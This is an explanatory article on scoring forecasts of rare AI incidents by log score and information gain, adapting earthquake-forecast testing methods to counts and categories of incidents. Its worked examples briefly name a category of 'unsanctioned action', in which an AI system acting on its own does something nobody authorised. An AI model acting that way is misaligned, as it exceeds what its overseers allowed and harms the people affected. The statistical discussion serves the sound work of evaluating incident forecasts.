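# Scoring forecasts of rare AI incidents by log-likelihood and information gain

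## What is being scored, and where the method comes from

Log-likelihood scoring grades forecasts stated as probabilities. Once the forecast period is over, the grader takes the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened and compares it with the score of a simpler forecast for the same period. Seismologists have graded earthquake forecasts in roughly this way since the late 1970s. Serious AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or helps to cause harm, resemble large earthquakes in some of the ways that matter for scoring, so the method seems a natural candidate for grading forecasts of them. Whether it works for AI incidents depends largely on how many there are to score.

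### Forecasts, rates and the Poisson distribution

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every possible outcome, unlike an everyday prediction, which names an event and turns out right or wrong. A single outcome can refute the forecast only if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of zero.

Both need a definition of what counts as an event. Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, a paper for a 1995 colloquium, showed how much such a definition has to contain. His sample prediction, of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in and around California during 1996, specified a maximum depth, limits of latitude and longitude, a time zone, and the two catalogues that would be used to determine the magnitude and location. For AI, an event is an incident that meets a definition everyone agreed on before the forecast period began. The resolved count is the number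 of events that occurred in the period and entered the record.

Most earthquake forecasts state rates. A rate is the number of events the forecaster expects, which need not be a whole number. Seismologists usually divide the region, the period and the magnitude scale into cells and give each cell its own rate. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, describe a typical grid with squares of 0.1 degrees, magnitude steps of 0.1 and a single five-year period. For AI incidents, a cell might be one quarter of the year, one category of harm and one level of severity.

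To get from a rate to probabilities, a forecaster needs a rule for how counts scatter around their expected value. The usual rule is the Poisson distribution, which holds when events occur independently of one another and the rate stays constant. If the rate is λ, the probability of exactly n events is

$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^{n} e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

where e is about 2.718 and n! stands for n × (n−1) × … × 1.

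Suppose five AI incidents meet the definition in a hypothetical year. One forecaster had predicted a rate of four, and another had repeated the previous year's count of two. At a rate of four, the probability of five incidents is 4⁵ × e⁻⁴ / 120, or 0.156, compared with 0.036 at a rate of two.

| Events in the year | Probability if the rate is 2 | Probability if the rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
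| 1 | 0.271 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.156 |
| 6 or more | 0.017 | 0.215 |

Counts this small vary a lot from year to year. Even if the true rate were exactly two a year, about one year in nineteen would have five or more events. Earthquake counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, because earthquakes set off aftershocks and so are not independent. AI incident counts may well vary more than predicted too.

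### Likelihood, bits and the log score

The likelihood of a forecast is the probability it gave to the actual record. In the invented year, the likelihood is 0.156 for the forecast of four and 0.036 for the forecast of two. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4.3, meaning that the record was 4.3 times as probable under the forecast of four as under the forecast of two.

If the cells are independent, the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the probabilities for all the cells. With many cells this product becomes tiny, so statisticians work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the highest possible score is zero, for a forecaster who was certain and right.

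Scores calculated with base-2 logarithms are in bits. In *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, Zhuang and Sornette (2026) introduce the bit with coin tosses. One toss of a fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty, and the uncertainties of independent tosses add up. Seismologists often use natural logarithms instead, and multiplying the resulting scores by 1.443 converts them to bits.

In bits, the forecast of four scores −2.68 and the forecast of two scores −4.79. The difference, 2.11 bits, is the information gain of the first forecast over the second. Dividing by the resolved count of five gives an information gain per event of 0.42 bits. One bit per event would mean an average probability ratio of two per event, and 0.42 bits means a ratio of about 1.34. Kagan (2007) points out in *On earthquake predictability measurement* that this average is a geometric mean. Suppose a forecaster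 gives one event eight times the probability that a rival gave it, and another event half the rival's probability. The gains are 3 bits and −1 bit, which average to one bit, or a factor of two. An ordinary average of the ratios would be 4.25, which overstates the forecaster's advantage.

The score uses a logarithm partly because this gives forecasters no incentive to misstate their probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the forecast they believe. If an event has a true probability of 0.25, a forecaster who reports 0.25 will average −0.81 bits. Reporting 0.5 lowers the average to −1 bit, and reporting 0.05 lowers it to −1.14. The log score meets the definition for any true probability p*. If the forecast is p, the expected score is p* log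 p + (1 − p*) log(1 − p), and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the maximum at p = p*.

Seismologists had for some years also ranked forecasts by a gambling score, which treats forecasters' probabilities as bets against one another. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is in general improper, and that the direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts take part.

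The main alternative to the log score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). It is also proper, but if the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who answers "never" gets a better expected Brier score than one who answers 3 in 1,000. Under the log score, "never" has an expected score of minus infinity, since the event can happen. For anyone worried about rare disasters, the log score seems to treat overcautious forecasters more fairly. Its drawback is that information gains have no upper or lower bound, so a few events in cells with very low forecast probabilities can decide an entire comparison.

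### The forecast to beat

Some years are harder to forecast than others, so a log score of −2.68 bits can't be judged on its own. Graders compare it with the score of a reference forecast, a simple one that anyone could have made.

Without one, a forecaster with no insight can appear skilled, as Jackson's sample prediction shows. Earthquakes that fit his definition occur about 1.5 times a year, so the Poisson chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻¹·⁵, or 0.78. Jackson made a similar complaint about M8, an algorithm that declares periods of raised earthquake probability. Its alarms had apparently covered 39 of 44 strong earthquakes while taking up only 20% of the space and time. But most strong earthquakes occur in a small part of the map, and alarms declared at random times in the active parts would also have caught some of them.

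The same arithmetic applies to a failed prediction. Seismologists gave a 0.95 probability to an earthquake at Parkfield, California, between 1983 and 1993. The long-run rate there was about one every 22 years, which gives a 0.37 probability of at least one in ten years. No earthquake came, so the prediction lost 3.7 bits relative to that reference. It would have gained 1.4 bits if one had. Jackson adds that nobody had rigorously defined the predicted event, and that most of the scientists involved responded by adjusting the parameters and keeping the theory.

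Kagan warned that seismologists test their algorithms against a Poisson process even though earthquakes do not follow one, and that a weak reference biases the result. For AI incidents, the obvious reference is last year's rate. If incidents are increasing, that reference is also weak, and anyone who extends the trend will beat it.

### From a score per earthquake to a standing test

Yan Kagan and Leon Knopoff proposed the per-event score in 1977. For each earthquake in a catalogue, they divided its probability under their model, given everything that had happened before, by its probability under a Poisson process. They averaged the base-2 logarithms of these ratios.

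Interest in such measures grew as hopes of predicting individual earthquakes faded. Zhuang and Sornette trace the turning point to a seven-week debate in *Nature* in the late 1990s on whether reliable prediction was a realistic goal. Researchers moved from debating whether earthquakes are predictable to asking how predictable they are and testing probabilistic forecasts.

Kagan's 2007 formulas apply to very long records. Kagan (2009), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, considered smaller samples and gave a standard error, the typical distance between a score computed from a sample and its expected value. His two test regions in the western Pacific still had 108 and 170 earthquakes.

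Around the same time, researchers began testing their models together. In *Earthquake likelihood model testing*, Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2007) set out the rules for a contest between models for California. Contestants had to forecast rates for the same cells and could not adjust their models to fit the test data. Because they had not agreed on a single reference forecast, the rules provided for comparing the models in pairs. All forecasts were due before 1 January 2006, when the five-year test began.

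The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) made this arrangement permanent. It started in California in 2007, and by 2018 its four centres were testing more than four hundred models and versions of models, according to Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*. Its central rule is prospective testing, which means scoring forecasts only on events that come after them, because modellers who test on past earthquakes may have built features of those earthquakes into the model, knowingly or not. Participants in a CSEP experiment agree beforehand on the region, the cells, the catalogue and the score, and neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret the observations afterwards. For the daily forecasts in California, research groups handed over their code and the testing centre, rather than the modellers,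 ran it every day, according to Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*.

Bayona, Serafini and colleagues published the results of that experiment in August 2026, in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. The experiment covered 27 models, 51,625 next-day forecasts and 597 earthquakes over eleven years. The reference was a map of earthquake rates that stays the same from day to day, so a model's information gain over it measures how much daily updating improved the forecasts.

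### What changes with AI incidents

Severe AI incidents are rare, so a forecaster can be wrong about them for years before anyone can notice. They also do serious harm, so it is worth knowing whose warnings to act on. Forecasters already put probabilities on these incidents and are familiar with the log score. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, grades them with variants of it, according to Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*. Seismology adds a worked-out practice for forecasting whole families of events by rate, with a standard error on the result.

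Three differences between earthquakes and AI incidents could stop the method from transferring. AI incidents severe enough to matter are far rarer than moderate earthquakes in California, which occurred more than fifty times a year during the CSEP experiment.

No instrument records AI incidents. Seismometers register an earthquake whether or not anyone wants it known, although Schorlemmer and colleagues list missing small earthquakes among the limits of their data. An AI incident enters the record only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI system and reports it.

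AI systems also change within months, as do the number of people who use them and what they use them for, so a long record of past incidents may describe systems that hardly anyone still runs. California's faults, by contrast, had not changed much in a century. One of the California models took its parameters from earthquakes between 1898 and 1984. Without being updated, it forecast about 678 earthquakes for 2007 to 2018, when 579 occurred, an error that Bayona and colleagues put at 17%.

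The question is whether the method can distinguish a good incident forecaster from a poor one, and how many events that takes. Earthquake forecasts in California give a rough idea of the number. Between August 2007 and January 2009, with 69 earthquakes in 47 cells, one daily model beat the unchanging map by a statistically significant margin. Between July and October 2012, with 27 earthquakes in 15 cells, even the two best daily models had gains too small to distinguish from chance.

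## How a forecast is scored on where events fall

In the invented year, the forecaster who expected four incidents gained 0.42 bits per event over the one who expected two, only because four was closer to the actual number. Most forecasts also specify where the events will fall, such as on which stretch of coast or, for AI, in which category of harm. Kagan's information score measures only how well a forecast predicts these locations. Calculating it requires only the forecast, a reference forecast and a list of the events that occurred.

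### One event at a time

The score applies Kagan and Knopoff's 1977 calculation to places. For each event, look up the density that the forecaster gave to the place where it happened, meaning the expected number of earthquakes per square kilometre per day, and divide it by the reference density there. The average of the base-2 logarithms of these ratios is the information gain per event:

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\xi_i}$$

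Here n is the resolved count, λᵢ is the forecast density at the location of event i, and ξᵢ is the reference density there. Kagan's reference spreads the region's earthquakes evenly over its area, so ξ is the same everywhere.

One earthquake that Kagan scored fell in a cell just east of Taiwan. The forecast density there was 1.48 × 10⁻⁷ and the reference density was 2.63 × 10⁻⁹, a ratio of 56, so the earthquake added log₂ 56, or 5.8 bits, to the sum. An earthquake where the forecast density is below the reference density subtracts bits from it.

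Kagan illustrates the score with a region divided into three zones. The first covers 10% of the area and has 40% of the events, so events there are four times as dense as they would be if they were spread evenly across the region.

| Zone | Share of area | Share of events | Density ratio | Bits per event | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
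| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.6 bits per event. Raising 2 to the power of the score gives the probability gain, which here is 2⁰·⁶, or about 1.5. A forecaster who knew these shares would give the places where events occur, on geometric average, about 1.5 times the density that a random guess gives them. Some seismologists use "probability gain" for the ratio in a single cell, as in *A prospective earthquake forecast experiment in the western Pacific* (Eberhard, Zechar and Wiemer, 2012).

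The 0.6 bits is an expected score, because it weights each zone by the share of events that the forecast assigns to it. This expected score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative, although the score on actual events can be. *Earthquake magnitude dependence* (2026) uses the average gain per earthquake to compare two laws for earthquake magnitudes, and makes the same distinction between expected and realised gain.

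### The test in the western Pacific

Kagan tried the score on forecasts that he and David Jackson had made for the northwest and southwest Pacific. They took the shallow earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more from 1977 to 2003, smoothed each one over its surroundings, and added up the results. They also spread 1% of the total rate evenly over each region so that no place had a density of zero. In the northwest, the forecast densities ranged from 0.01 to 68 times the reference density. An earthquake in one of the cells with the lowest forecast density would have scored −6.6 bits.

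He then scored the forecasts on the earthquakes of 2004 to 2006.

| | Northwest Pacific | Southwest Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes scored | 108 | 170 |
| Expected score if the forecast is right (bits per event) | 2.36 | 3.38 |
| Observed score, using actual locations | 2.41 | 3.28 |
| Observed score, using the centre of each cell | 2.37 | 3.05 |

The expected scores correspond to probability gains of about 5 and 10. Kagan judged both forecasts successful because the scores at the actual locations differed from the expected scores by less than the standard error of roughly 0.2 bits.

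Comparing the expected score with the observed score is a good way to check for overconfidence. Kagan and Jackson (2010), in *Earthquake Forecasting in Diverse Tectonic Zones of the Globe*, varied the distance over which they blurred past earthquakes in the northwest Pacific. At 2.5 km, which gives a sharply peaked map, the expected score was 3.10 bits but the observed score was only 2.12. At 15 km, the expected score was 2.36 and the observed score 2.40. The sharper map put too much weight on the exact spots where earthquakes had already happened. Any forecaster can raise the expected score by concentrating the forecast, so the expected score means little without the observed one.

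The northwest forecast also shows why CSEP scores forecasts only on earthquakes that happen after they are made. It scored 3.60 bits per event on the 1977–2003 earthquakes used to build it, but 2.37 on those from the next three years (both at cell centres). A forecaster who tests an AI incident model on the incidents that inspired it should expect a similar drop on new ones.

A later test in the same regions shows what can happen without the 1% that Kagan and Jackson spread evenly. Eberhard and his co-authors scored three models on the earthquakes of 2009 and 2010. One of them, TripleS, gave some cells a rate of zero or close to it. In 2010, an earthquake in the northwest struck a cell to which TripleS had given a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ a year, compared with an average of 0.0026 across its cells. Relative to an even spread, that earthquake lowered the model's score by about 25 bits, or 0.7 bits per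 event when averaged over the region's 36 earthquakes that year. Spreading 1% evenly would have limited the loss to 6.6 bits. TripleS still came first when the researchers pooled both regions and both years, although its lead over the second model was within the margin of error.

### Categories in place of map cells

The formula works for anything a forecaster can divide into cells. *Likelihood analysis of earthquake focal mechanism distributions* (2014) applies it to the orientation of faults. For AI incidents, incident categories can replace the map cells, and the share of incidents in each category can replace the density.

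Suppose a forecaster predicts before the year begins that 60% of incidents will be misuse (a person uses an AI system to do harm), 30% malfunction (a system fails at its task) and 10% unsanctioned action (an AI system working on its own does something nobody authorised). The reference forecast gives each category one third. Of the five incidents in the invented year, three were misuse, one was a malfunction and one was an unsanctioned action.

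| Category | Forecast share | Ratio to reference | Bits per incident | Incidents | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 3 | 2.54 |
| Malfunction | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.15 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Unsanctioned action | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.74 | 1 | −1.74 |

The total is 0.65 bits. That is 0.13 bits per event, or a probability gain of 1.10. If the forecast is right, the expected score per event is 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 1.74, or 0.29 bits.

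Most of the shortfall comes from the one unsanctioned action. At a share of 10%, five incidents would include an average of 0.5 such actions, and the one that occurred loses the forecaster 1.74 bits. If that incident had been a second malfunction, the score would have been 0.45, so a single disputed classification could more than triple the forecaster's gain.

To find the highest score any forecast could have achieved, seismologists sometimes score a "perfect" forecast, made in hindsight by setting each cell's rate to the number of earthquakes that occurred in it. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) puts its probability gain over a typical Italian forecast at around 10,000 per earthquake. For the five incidents, the hindsight forecast has shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and gains 0.21 bits per event over the reference. No forecast could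 therefore have reached 0.29 on these incidents, and 0.13 looks rather better compared with the maximum of 0.21.

The maximum gain is low because there are only three categories. Even if every incident fell into one category and the forecaster had been sure of it, the gain over an even reference would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The northwest Pacific map had 14,641 cells, which allows a much larger gain. Finer categories would also raise the maximum for AI forecasters, but with five incidents a year, almost all the categories would stay empty.

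### The reference decides the size of the gain

Kagan cautions against reading too much into his own figures, since the boundaries of both Pacific regions had already been chosen to take in as many earthquakes as possible in a small area. Extending either region into quiet parts of the Earth would raise the score considerably, because the reference would then put much of its density where earthquakes almost never happen. He estimates that the probability gain over the whole globe would be between 10 and 25, or 3.3 to 4.6 bits. For a similar smoothing model, other researchers had found gains of 4.5 in New Zealand, 3.4 in California and only 1.6 in Japan and Greece. Kagan attributes these low values to their choice of regions, which included only seismically active areas.

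AI categories allow the same inflation. Suppose a fourth category is added in which nothing happens, such as incidents aboard crewed spacecraft. The forecaster gives it a share of zero, so the forecaster's other shares stay the same, while the reference share for each category falls from a third to a quarter. Each incident then adds an extra log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, and the score per incident rises from 0.13 to 0.55. With three such empty categories, it reaches 1.13.

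The gain also depends on how the categories are divided, a problem that maps don't have. If a seismologist cuts a map cell in half, each half has half the area and the reference density stays the same. Categories have no area, so splitting one can change the reference. Suppose somebody splits misuse into fraud and cyberattacks, and the forecaster gives each of them 0.3. A reference with equal shares for all four categories now gives misuse a total of one half. If the three misuse incidents stay as they were, the gain falls to −0.05 bits per event, so the forecaster appears to have done worse than a random guess.

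The reference shares could instead come from past incidents, but the previous year had only two. If one was misuse and the other a malfunction, the reference gives unsanctioned action a share of zero, and the first such incident gives the forecaster an infinite gain. Kagan and Jackson's remedy works here too. Spreading 1% of the reference evenly over the three categories reduces the gain to 1.00 bits per event, nearly all of it from one incident. Spreading 10% reduces it to 0.37, and there is no clear reason to prefer either percentage.

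| Reference for the same forecast and the same five incidents | Gain (bits per event) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares, three categories | 0.13 |
| Equal shares, one empty category added | 0.55 |
| Equal shares, three empty categories added | 1.13 |
| Equal shares, misuse split in two | −0.05 |
| Last year's two incidents, with 1% spread evenly | 1.00 |
| Last year's two incidents, with 10% spread evenly | 0.37 |

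Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, solved the equivalent problem for earthquake alarms. Researchers can measure the space covered by alarms by its area or by its share of past earthquakes. Molchan proved that only the second measure always scores random guesses as random. Measuring by area allows the flaw that Jackson saw in M8. Molchan therefore uses "probability gain" to mean the ratio of the forecast rate to the average rate in the same place, so a forecaster who knows only where earthquakes usually happen has a gain of one.

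Kagan and Jackson concede that nobody could call an even spread of earthquakes a "sensible" hypothesis. Using it as the reference does little harm when comparing two forecasts, because the reference rate ξ cancels out, so the difference between their scores is the average of log₂(λ_A/λ_B).

*Constructing global stationary seismicity models from the long-term balance of interseismic strain* (Bayona Viveros, 2020) reports a global test, carried out with Anne Strader and others, that shows how much the information gain depends on the reference forecast. The test scored four forecasts on 209 earthquakes between October 2015 and September 2017. A smoothing model of the Kagan and Jackson type gained 4.43 bits per event over a forecast that spreads earthquakes evenly across the Earth. GEAR1, which combines smoothing with measurements of how fast the Earth's crust is deforming, gained 4.56. Both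 probability gains exceed 20, but GEAR1 beat the smoothing model by only 0.13 bits per event, a probability gain of 1.09. Most of the roughly 4.5 bits came from knowing roughly where the world's earthquake belts are, which seismologists already know.

GEAR1's lead over the smoothing model also changed less than the scores did. GEAR1's score fell from 4.95 bits in the first year to 4.18 in the second, while its lead fell from 0.17 bits to 0.12. The smoothing model's score fell by nearly as much as GEAR1's. Without that comparison, a reader might have concluded that GEAR1 was getting worse.

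*Ranking some global forecasts with the Kagan information score* (Bird, 2018) restricts the score to comparing forecasts that cover the same area and use the same rules for selecting earthquakes. Under those conditions, the four global models ranked consistently over three years of testing. AI forecasters likewise have to agree on the list of categories and the definition of an incident. If one forecaster gains 0.5 bits on one organisation's categories and another gains 1 bit on a different organisation's, we can't tell from those gains which forecaster is better. Even with an agreed list, the gain over equal shares is a poor choice of main result. The gain over a competent rival, or over a reference that uses the past record, is more informative.

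### Shares and totals

The score leaves out how many events the forecaster expected. Kagan and Jackson scale both the forecast and the reference to the number of earthquakes that occurred, so the two can differ only in their pattern. Without an adjustment like this, a forecaster could gain an extra bit per event by doubling every rate on the map. Eberhard and colleagues note that a forecast with very high rates everywhere would then always seem superior.

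This omission is serious for AI incidents. A forecaster who expected four incidents and one who expected four thousand both score 0.13 bits per event if they split them among the three categories in the same proportions. In a year without incidents, neither gets a score because there is nothing to average, even though the second forecaster was badly wrong. People who follow warnings about AI incidents mostly want to know how many to expect, and a score can only measure that if it penalizes forecasters for predicted events that didn't happen.

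## Why events that did not happen must also count

If forecasters can choose how many incidents to predict in total, a score based only on the events that occurred rewards exaggeration. In the invented year, which had five incidents, a forecaster who doubled every rate would gain five bits without forecasting any better, and one who multiplied every rate by a thousand would gain about 50.

### The forecaster's dilemma

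Judging forecasts only after a disaster creates the same incentive, because always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects examples from the press. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, commentators credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison, although the supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

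Lerch and colleagues showed how strong the effect can be with 10,000 simulated observations. Each came from a bell curve whose centre moved from one observation to the next. The "perfect" forecaster knew the centre each time, and the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew the centre but added 2.5 standard deviations to it. The table gives the three forecasters' average log scores in bits.

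| Forecaster | All observations | Largest 5% of observations only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.76 | −3.32 |
| Unconditional | −2.05 | −4.37 |
| Extremist | −8.51 | −2.71 |

The extremist ranks last on the full record, by more than six bits, but first when only the extreme cases are scored. The strength of this dilemma depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When knowing the centre almost determines the outcome, the perfect forecaster ranks first on the extreme cases too. AI incidents are probably hard to predict, so anyone grading forecasts of them should expect the dilemma at close to full strength.

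The log score stops being proper if the grader multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. Forecasters then do best by reporting their beliefs multiplied by that weight. In the simplest case, where a grader scores a yes/no question only if the answer turns out to be yes, the best forecast is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Asking who predicted a particular incident also selects by outcome. Selecting by forecast is safe, so a grader can take all the questions to which a forecaster gave more than 20% and count how many resolved yes.

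One fix is to keep the ordinary cases in the record but in less detail. The forecaster gets the usual log score for an extreme observation and, for any other observation, the logarithm of the probability they gave to "nothing extreme". This ranks the simulated forecasters correctly again, with −0.24 bits for the perfect one, −0.29 for the unconditional one and −3.18 for the extremist.

### A charge for every predicted event

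For event counts, the Poisson distribution supplies the missing term. If a forecast gives cell c the rate λ_c and n_c events occur there, the log score for all the cells together is

$$\sum_{c}\left(n_c\log_2\lambda_c-\lambda_c\log_2 e-\log_2 n_c!\right)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it cancels when a grader compares two forecasters. The first term adds the logarithm of the forecast rate once for every event. The middle terms add up to the total number of events the forecaster expected, which seismologists write as Λ, multiplied by log₂ e, or 1.443. The information gain of forecaster A over forecaster B is therefore

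$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\lambda_{A,i}}{\lambda_{B,i}}-1.443\,(\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B)$$

where the sum runs over the n events that occurred. The sum is the events-only score from before, and the rest is a charge of 1.443 bits for every event that A expected beyond B's total.

Most of the penalty a forecast receives for its predicted rates comes from empty cells, where no incident occurred. A forecaster who assigns a cell the rate λ gives it a probability of e^−λ of staying empty, and the base-2 logarithm of that probability is −1.443λ. Montcho, Rue and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning in *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process*. When they test a model on hidden data, they hide whole regions, including the empty ground, because testing on individual events alone would assess only part of the model's performance.

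If the original total was right, doubling every rate no longer improves the expected score. It adds an average of one bit per expected event but subtracts 1.443, for a net loss of 0.44 bits. Halving every rate loses an average of 0.28 bits per expected event.

### Six incidents against two

Suppose forecaster A expects six incidents in a year and forecaster B expects two, and both divide them among the categories in the same proportions. In every category, A's rate is three times B's, so each incident that occurs raises A's score relative to B's by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A's score is also reduced by 5.77 bits relative to B's because A expected four more incidents.

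| Incidents in the year | A's information gain over B (bits) | Likelihood ratio | Gain per event (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.77 | 55 to 1 for B | undefined |
| 1 | −4.19 | 18 to 1 for B | −4.19 |
| 2 | −2.60 | 6.1 to 1 for B | −1.30 |
| 3 | −1.02 | 2.0 to 1 for B | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.5 to 1 for A | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 4.45 to 1 for A | 0.43 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 13 to 1 for A | 0.62 |

The two forecasts break even at 5.77/1.58, or 3.6 incidents, so B wins with three or fewer and A wins with four or more. The invented year had five, so A wins by 2.15 bits. An events-only score would put A ahead by 1.58 bits per event in every row except the first, including the rows where B was much closer to the truth.

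A grader can learn more about these two forecasters from a year with no incidents than from a year with five, but the quiet year is easy to overlook because its gain per event is undefined. Suppose a quiet year follows the year with five incidents and neither forecaster changes their forecast. Over the two years, A trails B by 3.62 bits, or 0.72 bits per event. A grader who calculates the gain per event for each year and leaves out the undefined one will report that A is ahead by 0.43 bits per event. Graders of rare incidents should therefore report the total gain and the resolved count, and divide only after adding up all the periods.

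### Questions that resolve no

Many forecasts of AI incidents answer yes/no questions, such as whether at least one incident will occur by a certain date. A forecaster who gives yes a probability of p scores log₂ p if the answer is yes and log₂(1 − p) if it is no. Forecaster A's gain over forecaster B is log₂(p_A/p_B) on a question that resolves yes and log₂((1 − p_A)/(1 − p_B)) on one that resolves no. To get A's total gain, the grader has to add the gains from both kinds of question.

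Suppose A and B spread their predicted incidents evenly over the year and forecast each month whether at least one will occur. A's forecast of six a year gives a 39% chance for any month, and B's forecast of two gives 15%. Relative to B, A gains 1.36 bits in each month with an incident and loses 0.48 bits in each month without one. If the five incidents fall in five different months, A's net gain over the year is 3.42 bits.

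An alarmist who answers 99% every month would beat B by 13.4 bits on the five months with incidents, about twice A's margin there. On the seven quiet months, the alarmist would lose to B by 44.8 bits. Most questions about rare incidents resolve no, and a grader who drops those that do, because they seem uninteresting, will rank the alarmist first.

Yes/no questions lose some information, because a month with two incidents counts the same as a month with one. If two of the five incidents share a month, A's gain drops from 3.42 bits to 1.6. Shorter periods reduce the problem. With one question a day and the incidents on five different days, A gains 2.19 bits, close to the 2.15 bits from scoring the count. For a forecaster who already has rates, scoring the count is simpler.

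### When the counts are not Poisson

The formula came from the Poisson distribution, which AI incidents may well not follow. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts*, proved that this doesn't matter for ranking forecasts of expected counts. If the true average count is μ, a forecast of λ has an expected score of μ log₂ λ − 1.443λ, leaving out the term that cancels. This score is largest when λ equals μ, however the counts scatter around their average. Dependence between cells doesn't matter either, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its parts are dependent.

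Brehmer and colleagues used simulations to test a closely related score on four kinds of random point pattern, including one whose points repel each other and two whose points cluster. They compared five faulty forecasts with the correct one. The results looked similar for all four patterns, although the scores varied more when the clustering was strong.

The proof concerns averages over many periods, so a single period can still favour the worse forecast. It also doesn't establish whether a particular gain is statistically significant. The likelihood ratios in the table do depend on the Poisson distribution. If incidents come in clusters, a year without any is more likely under a forecast of six than the Poisson distribution implies, so 55 to 1 overstates the case for B. The score also can't distinguish between two forecasters with the same expected count of five if one is sure the number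 will be between four and six and the other thinks it will be either none or fifty.

Brehmer and colleagues used the score to compare three models that forecast Italian earthquakes, along with a weighted average of the three. Every day from 2005 to 2020, each issued a forecast of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more for the following week in 8,993 cells. The FMC model always forecast the fewest earthquakes, so it scored best whenever none occurred. Over the whole period, it scored worse than the LM model, which did better in central Italy, where several earthquake sequences struck.

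In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues repeated the comparison after correcting how they had assigned some earthquakes to cells, and found that LM gained 0.36 bits per earthquake over FMC and 1.33 over the third model. They also proved that the information gain seismologists already report is the difference in average Poisson score multiplied by the number of forecast days. Seismologists can therefore keep using it for models that don't assume a Poisson distribution, as long as the forecasts are expected counts.

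### Log score or Brier score

The log score and the Brier score are both proper, but they rank forecasts that miss the true probability differently. If the true probability is p*, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score that is worse than the best possible by (p − p*)². This penalty depends only on the distance between p and p*, so forecasts of zero and 2p* have the same expected score. Serafini and colleagues point out that, for any true probability below one half, a forecast of zero therefore has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2p*.

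The table compares six wrong forecasts for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000.

| Forecast | Expected log score lost (bits per 1,000 questions) | Expected Brier score lost (points per million questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.7 | 81 |

The Brier score ranks a forecast of 1 in 10,000 above one of 3 in 1,000, and the log score ranks them the other way round. However, a forecast ten times too high loses almost five times as much under the log score as one ten times too low, so the log score doesn't simply reward higher forecasts.

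Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, thought meteorologists should give up the Brier score for this reason. In Jewson's example, an event has a true probability of 1 in 10, and the Brier score favours a forecast of "never" over one of 1 in 4. The likelihood favours 1 in 4 only in samples where the event has happened at least once, not in every sample, as Jewson says. Until the event happens, "never" has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. About 35% of samples of ten will not contain the event. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, about 90% of samples of 100 will not contain it. Until a severe AI incident occurs, then, the log score can't expose a forecaster who wrongly rules such incidents out.

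Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues give a different argument for logarithms, based on how people use forecasts. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the expected number of events exceeds a threshold, equal to the precaution's cost divided by the harm it would prevent per event. Any valid score for expected counts is then a weighted average of the losses from bad decisions at different thresholds. The squared error, the counterpart of the Brier score for counts, weights all thresholds equally. The Poisson score weights each threshold by its inverse, so a threshold of 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as a threshold of 1. Precautions against damaging earthquakes have very low thresholds because the harm is large compared with the cost, and the same is likely true of severe AI incidents. The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. In Italy, LM came first on squared error,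 while a newer weighted average of the models came first on the Poisson score.

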